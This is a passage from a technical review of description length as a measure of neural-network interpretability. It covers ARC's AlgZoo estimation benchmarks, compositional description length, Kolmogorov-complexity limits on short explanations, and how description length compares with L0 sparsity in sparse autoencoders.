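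The method failed on the third network, which has 432 parameters and 16 hidden values, takes sequences of ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that one hidden value approximately tracks the largest number so far, and that others track the largest number with one recent position left out. It used these findings to design a network with 22 hidden values that reaches 99% accuracy. However, its explanation of the trained network covers only 5 of the 16 hidden values. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC had no way to handle the errors in its approximations. ARC does not count the network as understood because it could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

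Two readers took up the problem in the comments. One fitted a formula to the inputs of four of the hidden values, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce it and had not looked at large parts of the network. The other, Martin Keane, sorted the hidden values by their role and described how they encode positions. Together they follow a spiral over time, with a smaller correction that depends on which of the two largest numbers came first. Hilton said this was getting close and asked for an estimate of the accuracy that used correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in examples. Keane replied with an analysis of which hidden values are active after each large input, which reduces the network to a chain of linear steps.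 He did not give an estimate. ARC's list of posts had no follow-up by November 2026, so the 432-parameter network remains a useful measure of how far this kind of understanding has progressed.

### From surprise to sampling error

*AlgZoo* has a second way of scoring explanations, which ARC now uses more. Someone should be able to use an explanation to estimate a network's average behaviour, but they could also run the network on random inputs and take the average. ARC compares the squared error of the two estimates for the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, running a thousand random sequences takes about 2.9 million multiplications and estimates the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate based on an explanation would have to be at least as close with the same number of operations.

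By this standard, ARC easily beats sampling on the 10-parameter network, because a few operations give an estimate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples. On the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matches sampling. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough, though still easier than fully understanding the network.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the reasons for the change. ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough, and it wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour too rare to appear in samples. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in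 total, and multiply the results.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible in at least a weak form. For every network, there should be an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's parameters, that allows an estimator to satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the error that sampling would achieve on average in the same time. In its first form, the conjecture has an obvious loophole, because the explanation could simply state the true average. ARC closes it by asking a random question about the network after fixing the explanation, and by requiring a small error averaged over all such questions. A single memorised answer no longer helps.

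The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it may not assume that inputs it has not checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network with n binary inputs outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked, and its known structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must estimate 100/2ⁿ until someone explains why the output is 1 elsewhere. This restriction separates an explanation of a network's behaviour from a mere observation of it, which surprise accounting did not do. However, Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

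The first large success was for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate approximate statistics for each layer in turn, including means, covariances and higher-order measures of how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

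So far, these results provide little evidence about explanations, because a random network has no learned structure to explain and the estimator receives no explanation. Higher-order statistics that the method leaves out can become important with training. ARC's 2026 prize contest for better estimates also uses random networks, not those in AlgZoo.

Description length becomes relevant again for trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that an explanation could be a structured probability distribution from which the network's weights look like a random draw. The explanation would then be the first part of a two-part code for the weights, and the estimator would treat the second part as noise. ARC doubts that this works as stated. If a network's first step were to scramble its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the structure that matters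 might be in the scrambled version. Winer reports that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and passing it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gives a less than even chance that explanations turn out to be about as easy to find as the networks themselves, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time.

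None of this requires a person to follow the explanation. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language and processed only by an algorithm. It may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. In *AlgZoo*, ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but is not sure that "interpretability" is the right word for it.

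## The view that the human reader's cost must be counted

ARC can ignore human readers because it wants an algorithm to process its explanations. Most interpretability researchers want to understand the network themselves, and a short description may not help them, for two reasons. It may be unreadable, like the zip file of the alarm's table, or it may be readable but take too long to work through. Suppose the alarm's 1,024 outputs come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number into a long sequence with no visible pattern. If the sender and receiver both have the generator and the starting number is 16 bits long, the message is as short as the rule about switches 3 and 7. But a person can't use the message to predict any output without running the generator, and running it doesn't show which switches matter.

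Kolmogorov complexity treats these two messages alike because it measures a program's length and ignores its running time. Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, so they model people poorly. They leave this problem to future work and suggest epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. Their own proposal is about descriptions whose parts a person cannot interpret.

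### Representation and interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues treat a network as a diagram of parts joined by wires. An explanation gives each part a description in human terms. They define its compositional description length as a sum:

L(total) = L(representation) + L(interpretation).

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and what each part computes, and it doesn't depend on the reader. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how the parts match concepts the reader already has, so it is higher when the parts are further from those concepts.

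The main theorem is that the total is an upper bound:

L(explanation) ≤ L(representation) + L(interpretation).

The proof has two steps. Anyone who has the parts and the wiring can rebuild the network's function, so the function takes no more bits than they do. Anyone who has the function and a method for translating it into human terms can then produce the explanation. (Strictly, each step also needs a few bits of instructions for combining the pieces.)

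Now suppose someone divides the network into different parts without changing what it computes, and the representation cost falls. The parsimony criterion states when this lowers the total:

decrease in representation cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost.

This is simple rearrangement, but it shows that compression alone is not enough. It also concerns only the upper bound. Under the paper's definitions, a new division of the network leaves the explanation of the whole unchanged, because it changes neither the function nor the translation method. It can therefore only shorten the route to that explanation. It makes sense to count this as an improvement if the reader has to follow the whole route, including the parts, the wiring and the translation.

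### When compression helps and when it hurts

Gauderis and colleagues give one worked example, a linear classifier that uses 64 input features to score two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or wire. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the fourth applies the same bit counts to one further step.

| Division of the classifier | Parts and wires | Weights | Representation cost in bits |
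|---|---|---|---|
| A single part | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three parts, with animals and colours entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three parts, with colours separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
| Two parts, one for animals and one for colours | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

In the entangled version, one part condenses 32 of the features into four numbers and passes them to both the animal part and the colour part. The colour part also receives the other 32 features, which are all it needs. Cutting its connection to the four numbers removes eight weights and saves 80 bits. A reader can then study colours without thinking about animals, so interpretation should not take more effort, and the criterion is met.

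Because the classifier is linear, the part that produces the four numbers and the part that turns them into animal scores can also merge into one. This saves another 608 bits but removes the four numbers. Suppose they stood for fur, horns, stripes and tail length, and describing the two original parts in these terms took 200 bits. The merged part weighs 32 raw features directly, and describing it might take 1,000 bits. Merging would then raise the total from 1,944 to 2,136 bits (excluding the interpretation of the colour part, which stays the same). If the four numbers meant nothing to the reader, the merger would be an improvement.

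Gauderis and colleagues note that their way of assigning bits to parts and wires is naive and that the direction of the change matters more than the exact figures. But the direction can also depend on how many bits they assign. At 55 bits or more per part or wire, splitting the single part into the three entangled ones would make the description longer.

The paper is purely theoretical. It has no experiments on trained networks, and it offers no procedure for measuring the interpretation cost in bits.

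### A code that favours readable parts

Without such a procedure, Gauderis and colleagues want to use the representation cost as a proxy for the interpretation cost. They base this on the principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like neural networks, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which are concepts that affect a network's behaviour but that people could not translate into human terms with any amount of effort.

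Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture. They regard the weak form as a precondition for interpretability research and ask others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. This is difficult partly because it applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined. Even the strong form is only the claim that people could understand a network given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory, so an explanation that takes a lifetime to read would satisfy it. Explanatory optimism could therefore be true even if short descriptions were no easier to read than long ones.

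Gauderis and colleagues connect description length to interpretation cost through the choice of code. A division of the network with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode, so a researcher can give shorter codes to divisions that people are likely to find readable, such as those with sparse connections, few dimensions or a hierarchy, by assigning them higher probabilities. They prove that if a shorter code never has a higher interpretation cost, every compression meets the parsimony criterion.

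The proof is sound, but it assumes the point in dispute. If length and difficulty always fall together, reducing one never raises the other. To check that a code has this property, someone would need to know how hard the divisions it ranks are to interpret, and could then apply the parsimony criterion directly. The condition is also very strict, because it implies that any two divisions of equal length are equally easy to interpret. The parameter lists of Bushnaq and colleagues would probably violate it, since two equally long lists can contain parts that interact in simple or complicated ways.

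Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. They argue that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description will fail and reveal this. That is true only if the code already ranks divisions correctly. With a wrong code, the search can succeed and return something short but unreadable, as when the animal parts merged. For readers who do not share the optimism, they suggest treating the code as a hope instead of a belief, because even a mistaken code comes with worst-case guarantees. However, those guarantees only limit the number of bits, so the description can still be hard to read.

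The choice of code therefore makes a hidden assumption testable, though it doesn't settle the matter. Researchers could rank several divisions of a network by description length and see whether people find the shorter ones easier. The MNIST experiment by Ayonrinde and colleagues, in which the shortest code consisted of pen strokes, is a small, informal test of this kind.

Dividing a network into ever simpler parts could also produce a diagram too large to follow. On this point, Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function splits into pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and that the number of pieces grows polynomially rather than exponentially. A list of every addition and multiplication in a network already meets these conditions, so the theorem does little to show that a person could follow the diagram.

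### Short in which language?

Description lengths depend on the choice of language, and a code that favours readable parts is one such choice. Suppose the alarm sounds whenever an odd number of its ten switches are on. The language of rules from the first example can't shorten the description, because every rule is wrong on about half the inputs it covers, so the sender has to transmit the full table of 1,024 bits. If the language can also express "an odd number of these switches are on", the sender needs only 10 bits to name the switches and 1 bit to indicate which kind of rule follows.

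The standard answer is the invariance theorem, the formal version of the earlier point that switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant:

|K₁(f) − K₂(f)| ≤ c for every function f,

where K₁ and K₂ are the lengths in the two languages and c is the constant. The proof is short. Put an interpreter for the first language, written in the second, in front of any program in the first, and the result runs in the second. The constant is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the theorem to justify Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of simplicity, on the grounds that the constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions.

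The invariance theorem guarantees that two languages agree on which of two functions is simpler only if the lengths differ by more than 2c. For a small interpreter of 1,000 bytes, c is 8,000 bits, so the difference has to exceed 16,000 bits. Explanations for people are usually shorter than that. ARC's explanation of its circuit takes 23 bits, and its explanation of the 10-parameter network takes about 40. The theorem also requires languages that can express any program. SAE dictionaries, lists of parameters and the language of switches can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

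The problem is worse for a human reader, because an interpreter between a programming language and a person's concepts would have to include much of what the person knows. Gauderis and colleagues' interpretation cost is a constant of this kind, and it may account for most of the work a person must do to understand one network.

When a sender transmits a dataset's labels by first sending a network's weights, the message's length depends on the code for the weights, which is usually chosen for convenience. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) make this choice less arbitrary for transformers by proving that some codes are asymptotically optimal. With these codes, as the transformer gets more layers and room for longer inputs, the shortest message comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code could achieve, whatever the dataset.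 Their proof constructs a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer. Extra tokens in front of the input hold a program, fixed weights run it, and the code needs only slightly more bits than the program's length.

This removes the dependence on the code for the weights, but only in the limit and only up to a constant. Shaw and colleagues stress both restrictions and add that the guarantee applies to the shortest message, which training may not find. They tested this by having transformers decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Their code needs about 870 bits for the weights of a transformer they built by hand, which is right on all the longer sequences in the test. When they trained a transformer from random weights to minimise the same objective, it needed about 2.8 million bits and was right on only 60% of the longer sequences. A length obtained by training can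 therefore be thousands of times longer than necessary.

Their result is also about describing labels, not explaining a network. The transformer in their proof has a short description because it simulates another computer, but a reader would still have to understand the program that computer runs.

### Formal limits on short explanations

Rao asks how accurate a short explanation can be. An explanation of a function f is another function g, which counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most some threshold k. The smallest possible error is then

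ε(k) = the lowest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k.

The central result is that an explanation with no errors needs K(f) bits, so any significantly shorter one must differ from f on at least one input. This is almost true by definition, since K(f) is the length of the shortest program that matches f on every input. The result is also compatible with short explanations of large networks, because K(f) can be far smaller than the number of bits in the weights. The alarm network's weights take 6,176 bits, but a 51-bit message describes its behaviour perfectly, and even the 16-bit rule makes few errors.

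Rao states that, for almost every random yes-or-no function of n binary inputs, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This theorem covers too wide a range of lengths. For a random table of 1,024 outputs, a sender could list the first 614 and let the receiver assume that the rest are all "no", which would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or 185 bits in this case. With that correction, the theorem still limits short explanations of anything a network has memorised without a pattern.

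Rao also considers functions whose output changes no faster than a rate L as the input changes. A function like this with d inputs can be explained to within an error δ by dividing the input space into a grid and listing one value per cell, which takes on the order of (L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ) bits. The number of cells grows exponentially with d, and Rao concludes that networks with many inputs are inherently hard to explain. But this is an upper limit on the length, and a function that gives the same output everywhere needs hardly any bits however many inputs it has. The paper's lower limit grows only in proportion to d. Rao separately proves that an explanation can be much shorter if it has to hold only in a small region of the input space.

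The paper concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. This follows only if capable systems compute functions too complex for the threshold, and nobody knows K(f) for any large network. The paper also equates "interpretable" with "short", so a pseudo-random generator with a 16-bit starting number would count as interpretable.

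### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think any single number can grade explanations. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, they collect the virtues that philosophers of science look for in a theory and apply them to interpretability. Simplicity is one of these, and it has three versions: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations:

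- simplicity, in any of these versions
- fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had seen when it was written
- being hard to vary, so that no small edit would improve the explanation.

They show the need for simplicity with what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input. This record is accurate, causal and falsifiable, and it proves that the network produces its output for that input. But it is as complex as the network itself and doesn't help anyone understand it.

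Their position is closer to description length than it first appears. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

log accuracy(E) − complexity(E),

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. With the sign reversed and everything in bits, this is the two-part code from the first section, L(E) + L(data | E). Someone who minimises description length is therefore already looking for an explanation that is hard to vary. Fruitfulness is different, because it depends on new data. Researchers can test it easily for a network, since they can run the network on as many new inputs as they like.

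The sum leaves out other virtues on the list. An explanation should describe a chain of causes inside the network and, ideally, appeal to general laws that hold for many networks. A short program that predicts every output might do neither. Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four methods (clustering, SAEs, compact proofs, and circuits, which are small subnetworks that perform one task) and found none strong on general laws. Compact proofs did best overall, but the grades are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and Jaburi has worked on compact proofs. They also say it is an open question which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability.

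### Do shorter explanations help readers?

In a direct test, researchers would give people several explanations of the same network that differ in length but not in error, then ask them to predict what the network does. Existing studies only partly match this design.

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) measured how quickly and accurately people used explanations of varying complexity. More complex explanations slowed readers down and satisfied them less, but hardly changed their accuracy. Extra lines slowed readers the most. This supports penalizing longer explanations, mainly because they take more time to use.

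A code saves bits by giving a name to anything that recurs often, as an SAE's dictionary does. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes the trade-off for human readers, who get a shorter text but have to learn another idea. Naming new concepts was expected to make readers faster, but in the 2018 experiments it consistently made them slower. This result is awkward for description length as a measure of interpretability, although readers might recover the lost time if the same concept came up in hundreds of explanations, as a dictionary feature does.

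Simple explanations can also fail to help readers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and see how a model's prediction and its explanation changed. They then predicted the model's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not help. This was true even for linear models that add up a weight for each word, which meet the condition of independent additivity. In *Explainable agency* (2024), Blom, Singh and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with an explanation, which does not guarantee that they understood it, depended on how well its causes fitted together. They concluded that including the causes relevant to the person matters more than whether the explanation is simple or complex.

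Testing explanations on language models costs less than testing them on people, but the models may not find the same things difficult. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) warns that a more complex explanation may help an algorithm that has enough data but make a person do worse.

Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the reader in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three smaller models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The reader predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the reader's accuracy.

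| Explanation of the first answer | Change in accuracy, range over three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential word or short span | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| The model's own justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

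The shortest explanations were useless, and three-sentence explanations helped more than one-sentence ones (16.9 points on average, compared with 13.8). But adding the most influential words to a sentence made the explanation longer and less helpful, so an explanation's content mattered more than its length.

A reader can also get better at predicting a network's answers without understanding the network better. When Hong and Roth gave the reader the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the reader's accuracy rose by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage that would have helped with any model, and the rest was specific to Llama.

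## Whether description length improves on counting active parts

Researchers who train SAEs usually count active features, because L0 is easy to compute and a short list of features looks like a short explanation. Few count bits or time human readers. Description length is worth the extra work only if it leads to better choices than L0 does.

The two measures are closely related. In the upper bound for an SAE's code,

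DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D),

the bracket is the same for all SAEs with the same precision B and dictionary size D. Length is then proportional to L0, and both measures rank the SAEs in the same order. They can disagree when dictionary sizes differ, when some features are active much more often than others, or when features are correlated.

The number of bits needed to index an active feature grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 features adds 4 bits to each index, so an active feature with a 7-bit strength takes 23 bits instead of 19.

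Unequal rates can matter more. Take 1,000 on-off features with an L0 of 10. If each is active on 1% of inputs, their entropies add up to 80.8 bits. If ten of them are active half the time and the other 990 share the remaining activity equally, L0 is still 10, but the total falls to 55.3 bits. A feature that is active half the time takes 2 bits per use, compared with 8 for one that is active 1% of the time. Description length therefore penalises very frequent features less per use, which is not obviously an improvement, since the scorer used by Quirke and colleagues could not interpret such features. The frequency-minimality loss for parameter components instead penalises each use more as frequency rises.

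Counting also becomes ambiguous when the parts differ in size. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) compares dictionaries for three driving world models, which are networks that predict how a traffic scene will develop. Each dictionary had 1,024 blocks, with 64 active per token, and the blocks contained 4, 8, 16 or 32 directions depending on the design. The four designs are equally sparse if blocks are counted, but the number of active directions ranges from 256 to 2,048. Larger blocks gave better reconstructions, but they needed more bits at equal error. Description length can be used to compare these designs, while L0 can't because it doesn't specify what counts as one part.

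### Two features or three

The main argument for replacing L0 concerns feature splitting. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE has separate features for its digits and its letters. Such a split can reveal a real distinction, but it can also waste space in the dictionary, as when an SAE learns dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

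Ayonrinde and colleagues show with a small example why L0 encourages splitting. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each either present or absent. One SAE has a feature for each, and both are active when both concepts are present. A second SAE has three features that are never active together: A without B, B without A, and both. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. If p_AB is the probability that both concepts are present, then

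L0 without splitting = p_A + p_B
L0 with splitting = p_A + p_B − p_AB.

Splitting therefore lowers L0 if the concepts ever occur together. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a "red triangle" feature that replaces "red" and "triangle".

With each feature coded at its own entropy, the lengths are

DL without splitting = H(p_A) + H(p_B)
DL with splitting = H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB).

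The table gives the results when each concept is present on 10% of inputs.

| Concepts | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, features coded separately | Bits, features coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (both on 1% of inputs) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Independent (both on 1% of inputs) | Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Correlated (both on 8% of inputs) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
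| Correlated (both on 8% of inputs) | Three features | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

Splitting makes the code longer if the concepts are independent and shorter if they usually occur together, but it lowers L0 in both cases. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that description length can limit undesirable splitting and gives a definite rule for when to split.

The rule is more permissive than the example suggests. With these rates, splitting shortens the code once the concepts coincide on about 2.5% of inputs, which is a correlation of only 0.16. For rare concepts, the entropy formula gives the approximate condition

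p_AB > e × p_A × p_B,

where e is 2.718. Splitting thus pays when two concepts coincide more than about 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. In the public GPT-2 SAE, an average feature is active on 0.26% of tokens. If such features were simply on or off, two of them would justify a third by coinciding once in 54,000 tokens, a correlation below 0.005. Many pairs of related features surely pass that test.

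Counting the dictionary makes the rule a little stricter. A new entry in that SAE's dictionary takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. For a pair that occurs together once in 10,000 tokens, the saving exceeds this after about 25 million tokens. SAE training sets are often much larger than that, so the added bits do little to discourage such an entry.

The last column of the table raises a more basic problem. Both dictionaries can represent the same four situations: neither concept, A alone, B alone, or both. A sender who codes the features jointly, using the probabilities of these situations, needs the same number of bits with either dictionary. Description length can therefore favor two features over three, or the reverse, only if the sender codes each feature separately.

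Ayonrinde and colleagues derive separate coding from independent additivity. They argue that if a reader can understand each feature alone, the total description length should be the sum of the features' lengths. But features can be easy to understand one at a time and still be correlated, and then the sum of their separate entropies is larger than the number of bits a sender needs. One can still defend the sum as a rough measure of a reader's effort, since the reader studies features one by one, but this defense rests on an assumption about people that doesn't follow from information theory.

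### Animals and birds

Their other example is a hierarchy. All birds are animals, so a "bird" feature only needs to be active when "animal" is. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of these mention a bird. An ordinary SAE can lower its L0 by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. L0 is then 0.10, and the code takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits.

The alternative is to send "animal" first and to send "bird" only if "animal" is active:

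DL = H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A) = 0.469 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.569 bits,

where p_B|A is the probability that an animal is a bird. L0 rises to 0.15, because a bird now activates two features. (The paper gives this L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.6. The second term should be p_B.) Someone judging by L0 would never choose the hierarchy, whereas its code is always at least as short.

The gain is less than 1%, and it shrinks as the concepts become rarer, to 0.04% if both were ten times rarer. The gain also comes from the code rather than the features, since a joint code for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" also takes 0.569 bits.

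The example also uses a different code from the previous example. If the sender codes "animal" and "bird" separately, as in the AND example and the five-step procedure for choosing SAEs, the hierarchy takes H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. That is clearly more than the split version takes, and L0 also favours the split version. Description length therefore favours the hierarchy only if the researcher has built the hierarchy into the code.

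The same incentive causes feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature covers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for words starting with S that might respond to 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who studies this feature will find a simple rule with exceptions they can't explain.

Researchers disagree about what causes splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, a split is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that apply the sparsity penalty to each input separately, and adds a penalty for choosing features inconsistently across inputs. The added penalty reduced both splitting and absorption without making reconstruction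 worse, and did not require calculating description length.

Having fewer features than there are concepts can also lead an SAE to mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues worked out a case with three concepts and a dictionary of two features, both of which may be active. Replacing a feature for concept B with a joint feature for A and B reduces the error whenever B occurs with A more often than without it. This condition depends on how often the two occur together, not on their correlation, and they found cases where mixing reduces the error even though the correlation is zero.

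### The practical case for sparsity

L0 has practical advantages that make up for some of these faults. Computing it takes only counting, without choosing a code, a precision for the strengths or a tolerance for error. It is also easy to control in training, since some SAE designs set it directly. Entropy is harder to train on, which is why Cho and colleagues used binary features. Researchers can also apply L0 to a network's own weights, as in weight-sparse transformers.

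In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot help choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size. They are right about the five-step procedure, which compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, because changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes the error. The objection doesn't apply to codes that also count the bits for the remaining error, such as Fel and colleagues' code, but these still require a decision about how accurately to transmit the activations.

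### Whether sparser dictionaries are easier to interpret

The theoretical faults would matter little if low L0 reliably produced interpretable features. SAEBench is the largest test of whether it does. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. They scored the SAEs on eight measures, including reconstruction and several tests that use known concepts.

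No single L0 was best on every measure, and the recommended compromise was 50 to 150. An SAE's reconstruction error at a given L0, the usual basis for comparing designs, did not reliably predict its other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn both broad and narrow features, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best at separating concepts.

The outside tests themselves need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated them with different random seeds and tracked the scores during training. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features, at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. The table combines the two papers' findings.

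| Test | What an SAE must do | L0 with the best scores | Result of the audit by Chanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Have features whose activity a language model can predict from a description | Low | Little noise, but no check against known features |
| Sparse probing | Let a classifier recognise a concept from a few features | Moderate | Most reliable, in a version with 113 datasets |
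| RAVEL | Let one fact change while related facts stay the same | High | Little noise in one of its scores, but no check against known features |
| Spurious correlation removal | Let a few deletions remove an unwanted association | Moderate | Fails |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Let deletions affect one concept and spare others | High | Fails |

A perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true features. Sparse probing had a correlation with recovery of between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE had room to learn.

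Even when the true features were known, the best L0 depended on the measure. Learned directions still matched the true ones well at high L0, but for most designs, the accuracy of when features activated peaked at some L0 and then fell as L0 increased.

Automated interpretability, the test that most favours low L0, also has the weakest support. Chanin could not check it against known features, because artificial activations have no text for a language model to read. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title. If these scores are about as high for an untrained network, they show that someone can describe when a feature is active, but not that the feature reflects anything the network learned.

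The automated scores and sparse probing can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Of the pairs that Mencattini and colleagues compared, the sparser and more accurate SAE had the better automated score in 89%, but it did better on sparse probing in only 35%.

A higher L0 also doesn't always lower the automated score. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025), two standard designs tended to score worse with 128 active features than with 32, but a hierarchical SAE trained to work with any number of features up to 128 scored almost the same at both levels. The apparent advantage of sparsity may therefore partly reflect how these SAEs learn to use additional features.

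Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether features with good automated scores are also useful for steering, which means strengthening a feature to change what a model writes. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on three language models. The rank correlation between the automated and steering scores was 0.30 overall and 0.54 among the SAEs with an L0 of about 50. It was −0.22 at an L0 of about 520 and −0.05 at about 820, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, neither is clearly different from zero. The overall correlation disappeared when they selected the features with the largest effects on the model's predictions. The automated score thus seems to predict usefulness better when L0 is low, but not for the features that matter most for steering.

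### When the code is too sparse

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments show most directly that a sparser dictionary can be worse. They used five known features, with an average of two active per input. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution and mixed one feature into the other four.

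As in the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, mixing reduces the error when too few features may be active. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they limited the SAEs to 5 active features. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE made from the true features. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it.

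Description length doesn't automatically correct this mistake. Both SAEs have 50 features and an L0 of 5, so the simple bound gives them the same length, and a code that includes the remaining error would be shorter for the wrong one. A tolerance strict enough to rule out both would require a higher L0. But nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, or therefore how strict the tolerance should be.

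Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested them on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Scores peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. They also propose a warning sign that needs no labelled concepts. When features mix, the average similarity between dictionary directions rises. This similarity was lowest at the true L0 in the larger artificial model, but it was nearly flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer, so they trust it more for ruling out bad L0 values than for finding the best one.

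An L0 that is right for the dictionary as a whole may still be wrong for individual features. At an L0 of 750 in another Gemma layer, some features seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. This would not show up in L0 or total description length, because both are totals over all the features.

Two reconstructions can also match on sparsity and error while each preserves information that the other loses, as Deshpande (2026) proved in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*. To influence which information survives, Deshpande added a training penalty that is large when linear predictors fitted to the reconstructions make different predictions from those fitted to the original activations.

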